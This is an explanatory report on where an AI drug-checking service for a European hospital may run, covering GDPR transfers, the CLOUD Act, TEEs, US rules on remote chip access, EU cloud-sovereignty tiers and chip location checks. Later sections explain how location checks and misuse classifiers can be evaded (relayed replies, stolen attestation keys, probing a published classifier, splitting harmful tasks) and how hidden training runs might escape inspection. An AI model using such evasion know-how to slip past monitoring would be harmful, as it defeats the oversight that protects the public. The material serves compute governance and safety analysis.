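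Letting someone in another country open data remotely can count as transferring it there, even if nobody moves a file. TikTok stored European users' data in the United States, Malaysia and Singapore but let staff in China open it remotely. Mondaq's *June Data Wrap* (2026) reports that the Irish regulator treated this as an unlawful transfer to China and fined the company €530 million, partly for not telling users. The Irish High Court upheld the fine in June 2026. By the same reasoning, giving an engineer in Seattle access to a patient's record on the Frankfurt server may be a transfer to the United States.

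Transfers to the United States are easier for now. In 2023 the European Commission decided that American companies certified under the EU-US Data Privacy Framework protect data adequately, so the hospital needs no extra safeguards to send them records. The EU's highest court had struck down two earlier arrangements, in 2015 and 2020. The EU's General Court upheld the new one in September 2025 (Wery, 2025, *Transfert de données personnelles vers les États-Unis*). Philippe Latombe, the French politician who brought that case, has appealed. In May 2026 Scott expected a hearing no earlier than the end of the year.

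The appeal may have become stronger in June 2026, when the US Supreme Court ruled that the president can dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission at will. The European Commission's decision had relied partly on independent American bodies to protect Europeans' rights, so the agency's loss of independence weakens part of the decision's basis. The hospital would be unwise to sign a ten-year contract that works only if the framework survives.

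If the framework no longer applied, the hospital would probably rely on standard contract terms and add its own safeguards. The EDPB (2021), the board of Europe's data protection authorities, issued recommendations on choosing those safeguards case by case. The board accepts encrypted backups abroad if the keys stay with the sender or with someone the sender trusts in Europe or another approved country. But in its draft, quoted by Mondaq, the board found no adequate technical safeguard for transfers to cloud providers that need readable data, and it kept the example in the final version. A language model needs readable records, so the drug checker fits that example when it runs on an ordinary server.

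### If the operator holds no keys

Suppose the drug checker runs in a TEE, and only the hospital and the TEE can decrypt the records. An American court could still order the operator to disclose the encrypted memory and disks, the hospital's account details, and the times and sizes of its requests. The CLOUD Act's clause covers such customer information as well as contents, but it doesn't mention decryption, and the operator would have no readable prompts to give.

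A court might then ask the operator to obtain them. Attestation would reveal altered software, but an interposer attached to the server would be harder to detect. *Defining the Scope of 'Possession, Custody, or Control' for Privacy Issues* (2019) points out that the Act never defines those words. A prosecutor could therefore argue that a company able to extract a key from its own machine controls the data. The argument seems far-fetched, because it would turn a duty to disclose into a duty to attack a customer, but the wording alone doesn't rule it out.

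Where the hospital keeps its keys therefore matters more than where the server is. If the hospital uses the operator's key service, a court may be able to order the operator to decrypt the records, so a European company or the hospital itself should hold the keys. A court may also be able to order an American developer to hand over any copies of prompts it keeps outside the TEE.

European law is less settled, because a TEE falls between the EDPB's two examples. The operator's machine needs readable data, as in the cloud example, but the operator's staff don't need to read it, as in the encrypted backup example. The board wrote both examples before NVIDIA sold a GPU with a confidential mode. The board's draft also required encryption to be "flawlessly implemented", a phrase the industry group DigitalEurope (2020) highlighted in its reply. After TEE.fail, Fabricked and the flaws in Meta's first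 design, few lawyers would want to argue that a TEE meets that standard.

A more promising argument is that data the operator cannot read isn't personal data for the operator. On 5 November 2026, Advocate General Szpunar, an adviser to the EU's highest court, considered when an internet address counts as personal data. According to Hunton's *Advocate General Issues Opinion on Dynamic IP Addresses and GDPR Compensation Claims*, an address is personal data for a recipient that has means "reasonably likely" to be used to identify the person. An operator without keys might lack such means, though the physical attacks on TEEs make this less certain. The opinion doesn't bind the court, and the case isn't about encryption.

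Even if the argument succeeds, the hospital can identify its patients, so the GDPR still governs everything it does with their records. It must choose a suitable operator and have a contract that covers security and breach reporting. The operator still has to protect the machines. A TEE helps most with the problem in the TikTok case, because an engineer abroad who maintains the server can't open the records on it.

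### Regions, sites and committees

The three technologies give the hospital different degrees of control over location. A serverless platform may send each request to whichever region has spare capacity, unless the customer pins the function to named regions. Pinning the function may not be enough, because logs, backups and the service that holds the keys can have their own region settings, and the operator's support staff may work on another continent.

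A cluster is in a known location, and an access committee usually decides which projects may use it. The hospital can ask the committee who administers the machines and from which countries users log in. If a European university runs the cluster, there may also be no American company that an American court could order to hand over data. The CLOUD Act's clause applies to any computing service offered to the public, and a university's research cluster may not count as one.

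| Option | Where the records are | What an order to the operator could produce |
|---|---|---|
| Serverless platform, region not pinned | Any region the operator uses | Readable records |
| Serverless platform, region pinned | The chosen region, apart from services with their own settings | Readable records |
| Cluster | One known site | Readable records, if the court has power over whoever runs the site |
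| Either one with a TEE and the hospital's own keys | As above | Encrypted data, account details and timing |

The hospital could adapt the model on a European cluster and run the daily checks on a commercial cloud. On the cloud, it would need both a pinned region and a TEE, because they serve different purposes.

### American export rules

#### Chips and rented computing power

The United States also controls who may use advanced chips, even after they have left the country. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, issues the licences. In January 2026, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* relaxed the policy on selling certain chips in the class of NVIDIA's H200 to China and Macau. BIS had previously refused licence applications for these sales by default, but would now judge each one separately. The policy limited shipments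 of each product to half the amount shipped to US customers and required buyers to screen their own customers to prevent unauthorised remote use.

Remote use had become a large gap in the export controls. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Chinese companies that could not lawfully buy the best chips appeared free to rent them in Malaysia, Singapore and other nearby countries. BIS had advised that selling computing capacity was not an export, because the provider ships nothing to the user.

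BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) reversed that position on 19 November. Exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips to any foreign data centre that they know will provide a large amount of computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The rule exempts systems that only recommend products or content. Following a presidential order, it uses the term "Super Intelligence" for AI.

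BIS measures computing power as total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is

1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800

The rule applies above a total of 12 million:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 GPUs

The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) gives a similar figure of about 750. A hospital that rents one server is far below that figure, whoever owns it, but the operator has to track the total that all such customers use.

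A serverless operator may find the rule harder to follow than a cluster operator, whose committee already knows who the users are. The threshold applies across "linked data centers", separate sites that share their work as one system, as a serverless platform's sites do when it moves requests between regions. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) advises operators with several sites to consider separating the capacity that serves the restricted customers.

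Operators must also find out who owns their customers. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that if a foreign data centre can't or won't provide enough information about its checks, BIS presumes the exporter knew of the forbidden use. The hospital should expect questions about its ownership even though the rule is not aimed at it.

The same rule requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts companies with American headquarters or parents. According to Holland & Knight, the rule also covers the United Arab Emirates, where only certain approved companies are exempt. No EU country is on the list, so the Frankfurt data centre can buy its GPUs without this licence.

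The rule is in force, but it may change. BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027, and data centres that already serve the restricted companies have until mid-February to obtain a licence. The rule's legal basis is also uncertain. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to give it power over remote use, which Congress has not passed. BIS still maintains that some of this renting has been illegal since 2023. A court may ask why BIS supported the bill if it already had that power.

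#### Model weights and the order of June 2026

The United States has no general export control specifically for model weights. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have created one. According to the trade-law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, it covered unpublished models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* records the May 2025 decision not to enforce the Diffusion Rule, which the rule of November 2026 formally removed.

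The US government can still restrict a single model. On 12 June 2026 it ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) explains that the company had to disable both models for every customer to comply. Anthropic understood that the government was concerned about a method of bypassing Fable's safeguards, and it considered the weaknesses found with that method minor. On 26 June the government let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the remaining restrictions on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to look for security risks and report malicious activity, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports.

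The order treated answering a question over the internet as an export, even though no weights left Anthropic's servers. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* calls this unprecedented and cites three BIS opinions, from 2009 to 2014, that took the opposite view of cloud software. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, asks whether the export is the weights, the computation or the model's capability. He worries that a series of such orders could become a general policy without public consultation.

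An order like this would have stopped the hospital's drug checker for almost three weeks. Neither the Frankfurt address nor a TEE would have helped. Installing the encrypted model on the hospital's own servers might not have helped either, because the developer's key broker might have had to withhold the key the next time a server restarted.

### Europe's plans for sovereign computing

The European Commission proposed its Cloud and AI Development Act nine days before the June order. The Act would require public bodies to assess how much foreign influence is acceptable for each use of the cloud, then choose a provider at one of four levels. Mondaq's *EU's Data Sovereignty Response To US AI Bans* sets out the requirements, and Digital Magazin gives the share of public-sector data that the Commission expects at each level.

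| Level | Main requirement | Expected share | Could an American-owned company qualify? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Data and infrastructure in the EU | 70% | Yes |
| 2 | Staff in the EU too, with protection against foreign access and sanctions | 20% | Possibly, if it separates its European business |
| 3 | Ownership and control in the EU, or in a country the Commission approves | 9% | Not alone, while the CLOUD Act applies |
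| 4 | European control over all software as well, with no exceptions | 1% | No |

A TEE could help an American operator reach level 2, which requires technical and legal measures to keep foreign governments from accessing customers' data. It can't help with level 3, which concerns who owns the company. A joint venture might pass that test, and Mondaq gives the example of S3NS, which works with Google and is a subsidiary of the French company Thales. The higher levels may apply to health, among other sectors, so a public hospital might have to leave its American operator however good the encryption is.

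None of this is law yet. Mondaq's *European Commission’s Proposed Cloud Sovereignty Framework Creates New Compliance Tiers* gives late 2027 as the target for adoption, and the Commission could later extend the assessments to private companies in some sectors. On 11 November 2026, the two members of the European Parliament who lead its work on the proposal published their draft report. According to Matheson's *European Parliament Presents Draft Report On The Cloud And AI Development Act* (2026), they fear "sovereignty washing", in which providers look for whichever label is easiest to get, and they demand accredited auditors and common standards.

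In April 2026 the European Commission hired four groups of mostly European providers for its own cloud services. In July it invited bids to build AI "gigafactories", very large computing centres for which it hoped to raise €20 billion in public and private funds, according to Mayer Brown's *The Proposed EU Technological Sovereignty Package And European Innovation Act* (2026). The European Parliament's draft report supports tripling Europe's data-centre capacity within five to seven years.

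### How much local control is worth

The best argument for local control is that a foreign government can cut off a service without consulting anyone in Europe. Reinier van Lanschot, one of the draft report's two authors, warned that "someone else can switch it off", and the June order showed that this can happen overnight. European ownership also removes the most direct route for an American warrant, and patients can take a European operator to a court near them. Latombe complains that Europeans have weaker rights of appeal than Americans when US agencies collect their data.

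A server's location does little by itself to protect data from foreign legal requests or intruders. An American company's data centre in Frankfurt is subject to the CLOUD Act, and the Justice Department has argued that location is often a poor basis for legal requests because large companies spread data over many sites (reproduced in HSToday's *Clouds Remain over Cross-Border Data Storage Amid Calls for International Model*). Hackers can also reach a badly run server from anywhere. Intruders broke into Fugaku and Lengau, both public machines in their home countries.

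Even a wholly European operator would depend on foreign technology. Mayer Brown cites EU estimates that Europe makes less than 10% of the world's semiconductors and relies almost entirely on the United States and Asia for the most advanced ones. The processors and GPUs in the hospital's TEE come from American companies, which also sign the certificates that attestation needs.

Raconteur's *EU Cloud and AI Development Act* warns that strict ownership rules might push institutions towards certified providers that can't run demanding AI work. European providers' share of their home market fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022, according to Techzine's *EU cloud plans in CADA are ambitious, but spare the US*, so few have the scale of their American rivals. The proposal allows for this by giving European value only 15 of 120 points in a tender and letting public bodies stay with an American provider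 if the alternatives cost disproportionately more.

The hospital can treat keeping its records secret and keeping the drug checker running as separate problems. Holding its own keys and using a well-run TEE will usually protect the records better than moving them from an American-run data centre in Frankfurt to a weaker European one. For the drug checker, it needs a model that no foreign order can withdraw, such as a smaller one with openly published weights, already installed on a European server. That model would be less accurate than the developer's best one, but it would have kept checking prescriptions through June.

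## What attestation can prove to regulators, and what secrecy hides from them

Limits on who may use advanced chips work only if a government can check that companies obey them. Attestation seems well suited to this because the hardware signs a report about itself that the operator can't easily forge. Suppose an American export inspector asks the Frankfurt operator for attestation reports from the server that runs the drug checker. According to NVIDIA's documentation, a GPU's report proves that the chip is genuine and runs authentic NVIDIA firmware. The processor's report adds a fingerprint of the software. The inspector will also want information that neither report contains.

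| Inspector's question | What the reports show |
|---|---|
| Is the chip genuine? | Yes, if nobody has stolen its key |
| Which firmware is it running? | The version |
| Which software did the virtual machine load at the start? | A fingerprint, which the inspector must match to known source code |
| What do customers use the software for? | Nothing |
| Where is the chip? | Nothing |
| What are the operator's other machines doing? | Nothing |

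A serving program such as vLLM has the same fingerprint whether it is used to check prescriptions or write malware. If the program loads the model's weights after start-up, the fingerprint may not identify the model either. The operator could also submit accurate attestation reports for 900 servers and use another 100 for forbidden work. To detect this, the inspector needs a separate list of the chips the operator bought.

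### Measuring distance by signal delay

Satellite positioning can't fill the gap in location. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* explains that attackers can fake GPS signals, which often don't get through a data centre's walls anyway. A research group's 2024 report, IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, found signal delay more promising. A trusted computer at a known place, called a landmark server, sends the chip a fresh random number. The chip signs the number with its private key and returns it, and the server measures how long this took. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 km per second, so

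greatest possible distance = ½ × round-trip time × 200,000 km per second

A round trip of 10 milliseconds places the chip within 1,000 km of the server.

Suppose an exporter sells GPUs to a data centre in Kuala Lumpur, and the nearest landmark server is in Singapore, about 300 km away. If a chip answers the server within 5 milliseconds, it must be within 500 km of Singapore. If a smuggler had moved it to Shenzhen, about 2,600 km from Singapore, the answer would take at least 26 milliseconds. Several servers can narrow the area further, because the chip must be within range of all of them. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) notes that high accuracy matters most near the borders of restricted countries.

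Real networks are slower than the formula assumes, because cables take indirect routes and equipment adds delays. A LessWrong post, *AI compute governance verifying AI chip location*, assumes 0.03 milliseconds per kilometre, six times the minimum for fibre. At that rate, a server must be within 100 km of the chip to get a reply in 6 milliseconds, and the reply proves only that the chip is within 600 km. Accuracy therefore depends on having servers nearby. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) reports a precision of 79 km for a B200 in a region with many servers and 298 km for an older V100 with fewer nearby. A precision of 298 km would be too coarse to distinguish a chip in Hanoi from one in China, which is less than 200 km away.

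A location check also requires the chip to respond quickly. Attesting a processor and GPU took 1.16 seconds in the EnclaveX tests. A location check that slow would prove only that the chip was within 116,000 km of the server, a range that covers the whole Earth. This may be one reason why *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) calls for a firmware update as well as a network of landmark servers. A rudimentary version already works on the H100.

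#### Delays, relays and stolen keys

A quick answer proves that the chip is near, because the operator can't make the signal travel faster. A slow answer doesn't prove where the chip is, since the chip may have been smuggled elsewhere, the operator may have delayed the answer, or the network may be busy. The checker should repeat the test, keep the fastest answer, and treat a chip that never answers quickly as unverified.

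Relaying the question helps a smuggler only a little. A computer in Kuala Lumpur could forward it to a chip in Shenzhen and return the signed answer, but the signal would still have to travel the whole distance. Radio links would save some time, because radio waves travel through air at about 300,000 km per second. An answer that arrives within 10 milliseconds could then have come from up to 1,500 km away, so a careful checker should use the higher speed in the calculation.

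A smuggler with a stolen key could defeat the location check by putting the key in an ordinary computer in Kuala Lumpur, which would sign every answer immediately while the chip worked in Shenzhen. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, call protecting this key the main security issue. Researchers have already extracted attestation keys from Intel and AMD processors. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, propose recognising each GPU by characteristics of its hardware instead of a key. In small tests, their method identified GPUs with up to 100% accuracy.

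### The Chip Security Act

The United States is close to requiring some form of location check. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would direct the Commerce Department to require a way to track advanced AI chips sent abroad or to monitor customers' stocks of them. Chipmakers would also have to report chips that may have gone to restricted buyers, according to *Pass the Chip Security Act*, a Washington Examiner editorial supporting the bill.

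A House committee approved the Chip Security Act by 42 votes to none on 26 March 2026 (The Lobby News, *Chip Security Act*). A week earlier, prosecutors had charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting NVIDIA processors to Chinese buyers (Bloomberg Government, *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case*, 2026). The Senate included the bill in its version of the annual defence bill, but in November the Trump administration had not endorsed it (The Korea Times, *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*, 2026). Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that the last lawmaker whose consent the sponsors needed agreed on 3 December to include it in the final version. Congress had yet to publish that version or vote on it, but it has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

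The requirement may prove flexible. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) accepted delay checks, regular on-site audits, or certificates from an American company that controls the chips. A later House draft (2025) gave the Commerce Department one year to introduce the requirement.

Supporters have good evidence that restricted chips are getting past the present export controls. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, traced restricted NVIDIA chips reaching China through universities and traders in Southeast Asia. On 30 November, the manufacturer Gigabyte said that it had shipped servers containing NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, reportedly found in Shanghai, to a customer in Malaysia. A delay check might not have located those servers, but it would have shown that they were no longer responding from Malaysia, which would justify an inspection.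 The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, argues that location checks would also let the government approve more exports, because it could be more confident that chips stayed with their buyers.

In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026) relays a claim by Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, that NVIDIA's representatives told him privately, though never in writing, that the company could do the tracking. NVIDIA did not comment.

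Tiahrt (2026), a former Republican congressman, argues in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* that the chip bills would add costs and uncertainty and drive customers to suppliers outside the United States. According to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*, China's cybersecurity regulator has asked NVIDIA whether location features could serve as backdoors, and NVIDIA denies that they could. A delay check needs only a chip's identity and the time it takes to respond, so it wouldn't expose the hospital's records. But the firmware that responds is closed, so a foreign buyer has to trust NVIDIA that it does nothing else.

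### NVIDIA's own tracking software

NVIDIA already offers a tool called Fleet Intelligence. Converge Digest's *NVIDIA’s New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform* (2026) reports that it became generally available in May. The customer installs a small program on each server. NVIDIA says the program sends data about the GPUs' condition to a service that NVIDIA hosts, and that the GPUs go through attestation daily or on demand. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reports that NVIDIA has developed a way to estimate a GPU's location from such data and network delays.

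Fleet Intelligence was voluntary at first, but on 30 November NVIDIA announced that it would make the tool a condition of doing business with overseas "neoclouds", cloud companies that specialise in AI, so that the Commerce Department can audit them. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that the tool covers more than 100,000 GPUs and that NVIDIA will also inspect sites after delivery. NVIDIA has not disclosed any penalty for refusing, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*.

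This weakens the industry's claim that tracking is infeasible, but smugglers are much harder to track than honest customers because they can leave the program off. TechCrunch, quoted in Korea JoongAng Daily's *Nvidia tightens chip tracking ahead of Huang's congressional appearance*, points out that the program cannot identify smuggled chips by itself. The program supports attestation only on the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations, which excludes the H100. Vendors were openly selling H100s at a market in Shenzhen, according to a report cited in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*.

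### Checking an international agreement on AI

Scher and Thiergart consider the harder problem of how the United States and China could check each other's compliance with an agreement to limit AI development. Either government might put great resources into cheating.

Scher and Thiergart would use trusted execution environments (TEEs) mainly when one country tests another's model. Both countries would approve the test program, and the TEE would run it without giving either side access to the other's secrets. Fingerprints of the code and weights would show whether the tested model is the one in use. Scher and Thiergart expected simple versions of this soon, but doubted that existing chips could withstand attacks by a well-resourced state. They also warned that the tests were still immature, so a TEE might correctly run a test that misses a dangerous ability.

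Checking that nobody is secretly training a large model requires more than TEEs. Under one proposal, a data centre would keep a register of its chips' work, and inspectors would rerun samples of it. The data centre would then have to show that too few unexplained GPU-hours remained for a forbidden run. Suppose the agreed limit is 10²⁶ operations and an H100 performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second. A run at the limit would take

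10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ GPU-seconds ≈ 69 million GPU-hours

A data centre with 100,000 H100s has 72 million GPU-hours in a 30-day month. If inspectors confirmed 90% of its work, the remaining 7.2 million hours would be far too few. But ten such data centres together would have enough unconfirmed hours, and so would one over ten months. Scher and Thiergart therefore think inspectors may have to monitor even relatively small sites.

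Another method would physically prevent sites from combining their computing power. Inspectors would let a group of, say, 128 chips exchange data quickly with each other but give the group a very slow connection to the outside. That connection could carry the text of a model's answers but not the much larger exchanges of data needed for training. This would take only minor changes to existing technology, and inspectors would not need to see any code.

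Once a powerful model exists, an overseer has to know about every running copy. A copy that leaves a monitored data centre can run on machines that nobody watches, so Scher and Thiergart favour keeping the weights inside with strong security and monitoring the building closely. Concentrating the chips in fewer places also reduces the number of governments that must cooperate. This would be inconvenient for the hospital, because running the developer's model on its own servers would add another site to monitor. Openly published weights are already beyond this kind of control.

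Much of the necessary equipment was still missing when Scher and Thiergart wrote. They describe a secure processor that would sit beside each AI chip and check its work, inside an enclosure that destroys the chip if someone tampers with it. They thought engineers could design and test one version in less than two years. Rerunning secret work would also require a data centre that both countries trusted, which they call a "tall order". In 2026, Gekker and colleagues still listed tamper-resistant hardware for storing weights as something to develop. Inspectors can already count chips and install cameras, and governments can interview staff and protect whistleblowers, but these methods depend on access to people and buildings.

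### Finding misuse in work the operator can't read

On an ordinary server, the developer or the operator can read prompts and stop a customer who asks for help with a cyberattack. If a TEE hides the prompts from both, they can no longer do this. Experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues wanted both secrecy and oversight. They ranked confidential computing fourth and methods for auditing AI companies and systems seventh among the most important priorities in AI security. Three methods can restore some oversight.

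| Method | What it reveals | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| A misuse classifier inside the TEE | Alerts about suspicious requests | Misuse that it doesn't recognise |
| Identifying customers | Who rents the machines | What they do, and who may be behind them |
| Recording the amount of computing | How many chips a customer used and for how long | The purpose of the work |

#### A classifier inside the protected environment

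A misuse classifier is a program, often a small language model, that rates prompts and answers for signs of harm. Inside the TEE, it could block a request or send an alert without showing anyone the text. With attestation, a regulator could confirm from the fingerprint that the classifier is present, and the hospital could confirm that only alerts leave the machine.

But nobody could read the flagged prompts to check which alerts were real. If a service handled 10 million harmless requests a day and the classifier wrongly flagged one in 10,000, it would raise 1,000 false alarms daily. An alert also reveals something about a prompt even if nobody reads it, for example if a doctor's question about a lethal dose triggered the alert. Publishing the classifier would let the hospital inspect it, but attackers could then practise on their own copy until their requests passed. They could also split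 a harmful task into innocent-looking questions.

This method works best when the developer supplies the whole service. A customer who rents an empty confidential virtual machine can load a model without a classifier, unless the operator accepts only approved fingerprints. That restriction would also require honest customers to get approval for every change to their software.

#### Customer-identification rules

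The American rule on remote access to chips, in force since November 2026, relies partly on suppliers identifying who uses them. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) notes that a supplier counts as knowing about a forbidden use if it is aware that one is highly probable, so ignoring obvious signs is no defence. The Legal 500's *Why BIS’s New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) advises companies to find out who ultimately benefits from the work as well as who signs the contract. NVIDIA is also asking its cloud customers for assurances that restricted companies won't use its chips remotely, according to a CNBC report cited in World Journal's *防走私 Nvidia加強AI晶片出口管控 靠這一招追蹤海外GPU流向*.

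The rule is meant to detect links to particular countries, not misuse. It is also narrower than a January 2024 Commerce Department proposal that would require American cloud companies to verify the identity of all their foreign customers.

The hospital gives up little secrecy by being identified, since the operator already knows who pays the bill. Identification is less effective against a customer who wants to hide. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) warns that shell companies can conceal who benefits from exported chips, and such companies could rent a server just as easily. Identifying the customer also doesn't identify the users of a service that protects their anonymity. Google knows that Apple rents its servers for Private Cloud Compute, but that doesn't tell it who is sending the requests.

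#### Recording only the amount of computing

Operators already count chips and hours to bill their customers, so passing these figures to a regulator would reveal nothing new to the operator. The figures could help enforce a limit on large training runs, but they are almost useless against a person who wants one dangerous answer, because a model can produce it in seconds.

An inspector could try to learn more from power use or network traffic. Scher and Thiergart think a state could probably disguise its work well enough to make this difficult, although temporary access to the code would help inspectors learn what each kind of work looks like. Better TEEs could make this even harder, because a TEE that hides a computation's timing and traffic from a spying operator also hides them from an inspector.

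A regulator could therefore match the method to the risk by requiring classifiers for models with dangerous abilities, and identity checks and computing records for customers who rent very large numbers of chips. A hospital that uses one server to check prescriptions would then have little to report.
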